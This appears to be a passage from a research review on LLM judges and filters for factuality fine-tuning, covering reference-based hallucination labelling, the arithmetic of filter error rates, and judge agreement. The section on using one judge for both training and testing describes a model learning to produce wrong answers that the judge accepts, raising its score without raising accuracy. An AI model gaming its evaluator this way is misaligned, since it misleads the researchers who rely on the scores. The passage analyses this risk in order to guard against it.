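Tan and colleagues also had a language model write endings for the same passages. The judges assessed these endings with and without the original ending as a reference. The table gives the percentage of these endings that each judge labelled "definite".

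| Prompt | GPT-4o, without → with reference | GPT-OSS-120B, without → with | Llama 3 70B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must follow logically | 90.5 → 94.4 | 79.5 → 93.4 | 38.3 → 81.6 |
| Factual correctness only | 71.0 → 77.3 | 66.5 → 79.5 | 14.5 → 45.5 |
| Invented terms allowed | 52.0 → 71.5 | 56.0 → 65.8 | 10.0 → 20.5 |
| Style and story events ignored | 43.4 → 62.5 | 53.0 → 54.8 | 9.5 → 24.7 |

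Giving the judges a reference raised the number of definite hallucinations they labelled in every case. Under the first two prompts, the increase was by far the largest for Llama 3 70B. A judge can't detect that a statement contradicts a fact it hasn't learned, but it can compare the statement with a reference. The researchers read the labels and concluded that the judges did better with a reference, but they don't report an accuracy figure.

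A higher count does not by itself prove better judgement, because the original ending is only one of many that could be true, and a judge may treat a harmless difference as a contradiction. The researchers therefore chose a prompt for training that includes an instruction to accept plausible differences and to use general knowledge as well as the reference.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o still often disagreed when given a reference. On the model-written endings, they agreed 72% of the time on average without a reference and 73% with one. With a reference, agreement ranged from 57% to 95% depending on the prompt. The 95% probably comes from the strictest prompt, under which both judges labelled more than 93% of endings "definite", so they would have agreed on most of them by chance.

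### How many false examples a filter leaves

Suppose 20% of the 10,000 examples in a training set are false, and a filter removes 71% of the false examples and 5% of the true ones. The 71% comes from *DKL* and is only illustrative, because that filter was meant to detect ill-formed pairs.

The filter removes 1,420 of the 2,000 false examples and leaves 580. It also removes 400 of the 8,000 true examples and leaves 7,600. The new set has 8,180 examples, and 580 ÷ 8,180, or 7.1%, are false. In general:

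false share left = *f*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)]

Here *f* is the share of examples that are false before filtering, *c* is the share of false examples that the filter removes, and *d* is the share of true examples that it removes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | False examples left | True examples lost | False share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false, 71% caught, 5% of true discarded | 580 | 400 | 7.1% |
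| 15% of true discarded | 580 | 1,200 | 7.9% |
| 21% caught | 1,580 | 400 | 17.2% |
| 70% false at the start | 2,030 | 150 | 41.6% |

Discarding three times as many true examples hardly changes the share of false examples in the filtered data, so a developer who checks only that share could overlook the loss. A filter that catches 21% of false examples, as GPT-4 did on the doctors' summaries, leaves most of them in the data.

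The data in the last row resembles the biographies written by untuned 7-billion-parameter models, in which about 70% of the claims were unsupported. After the same filter is applied, 7% of the remaining claims are false in a good dataset and 42% in a poor one. A developer therefore needs to know both the filter's accuracy and the original error rate to predict how clean the filtered data will be.

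Small error rates also add up in long answers. If the 10,000 examples are single claims and the developer merges ten of the surviving claims into each answer, an error rate of 7.1% among those claims means that about 52% of the answers will contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are spread at random.

### False claims kept and true claims lost

In practice, the labelling errors are systematic. Internal checks pass familiar falsehoods, and a separate judge that works from memory will pass them too if it learned the same misconceptions in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the filtered data then reinforces errors that are already hard to detect.

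Filters also remove true claims, either because the reference omits them or because the model never learned them. Both problems are worst for obscure subjects, which have short articles or none and seldom appear in pretraining data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports that MiniCheck tends to reject claims that are vague or require an extra step of reasoning, even when the article supports them.

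Filters can remove difficult examples as well as obscure ones. For FaithLens, Si and colleagues had a strong model label claims whose correct labels were already known, and discarded every example it got wrong. They warn that this can leave too many easy examples, so they added a diversity test, which keeps an example only if showing it to the model makes the correct label more probable for at least half of a varied set of other examples.

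Filtering out true claims doesn't always make the trained model less accurate, because some of them are unfamiliar facts that would have done harm in training. But it does leave the model with fewer examples about obscure subjects.

A direct test of the effect of label errors would be to train copies of one model on the same data, with a different number of labels deliberately reversed for each copy. Epistemic Training succeeded even though its probe let false claims through, which suggests that the error rate alone doesn't determine the result. This evidence is indirect, however, and doesn't show how much harm the false claims did.

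Preference tuning can also work with poor labels. FLAME improved factual precision even though its checker's rankings of answers correlated at only 0.34 with human rankings. One likely reason is that random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, whereas a consistent bias toward the wrong quality does not.

Tan and colleagues asked language models to choose between the original ending of a text and a version that a model had altered to include false or unsafe content. The judges tended to favour the ending that seemed more complete. Llama 3.1 8B chose the original between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the kind of text, which is about chance. Llama 3.3 70B did so 66% to 85% of the time. After training on this task, the smaller model scored above 90%.

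### When the same judge labels the data and scores the result

A judge's consistent errors matter even more when researchers use the same judge for both training and testing. The model can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the test then counts them as correct.

The error rates from *DKL* show how training could raise a model's score without making more of its answers correct. For answers from memory, the judge accepted about 76% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that answers correctly half the time would get a score of 42.5% from the judge. If training taught the model to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 20% of the time, its score would rise to 48%, with still only half its answers correct.

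Studies in this area often use the same model to filter the training data and to score the fine-tuned model's outputs. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, for example, uses MiniCheck for both, which could inflate the measured gains over the untuned model.

Tan and colleagues tested one model with and without the judge that had trained it, which makes their comparison unusually clear. They continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At each step the model wrote 16 continuations of a text, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them for factuality and general quality. Preference tuning then trained the model to favour the best continuation over the worst. The table includes Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model without this training.

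| Test | Who or what scores it | 1.4B model, before | 1.4B model, after | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing unseen text | Same judge, same prompt | 36.6 | 63.5 | 32.4 |
| Biographies, compared with the original model's | Same judge, different prompt | 50.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | Answer key | 22.4 | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options | Answer key | 35.9 | 42.5 | 44.2 |

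The small model gained 27 points after training on the test that used the training judge and prompt, and 5 to 7 points on the tests that needed no judge. These gains are not directly comparable because the scales differ. But the first test seems to measure something besides knowledge, since the larger Llama 3.1 8B scored half as much as the trained small model on it and slightly more on the other three. The larger model may have scored lower on the first test because it wrote more specific statements, which gave the judge more to mark as false. The gains on TruthfulQA are still evidence that some of the improvement was real.

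When the same model labels the training data and scores the results, researchers can check its scores by having people score a sample of the answers. Tian and colleagues did this for FactTune, and the improvement remained. Researchers can also score the results with a different judge. When Gu and colleagues did so for Mask-DPO, its lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 9 points to 2.

A second judge may share the first one's errors, especially if both learned from similar data. Zangooei and colleagues use different models to write and check the training data for their small judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an answer that should have the opposite label to an existing one, and DeepSeek-R1 checks the pair in both orders. They keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels, and then train a Qwen model on it. They cite earlier work that found checking most reliable when the checker neither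 wrote the text nor will be trained on it. However, DeepSeek made both the writer and the checker, so the two may still make some of the same errors.
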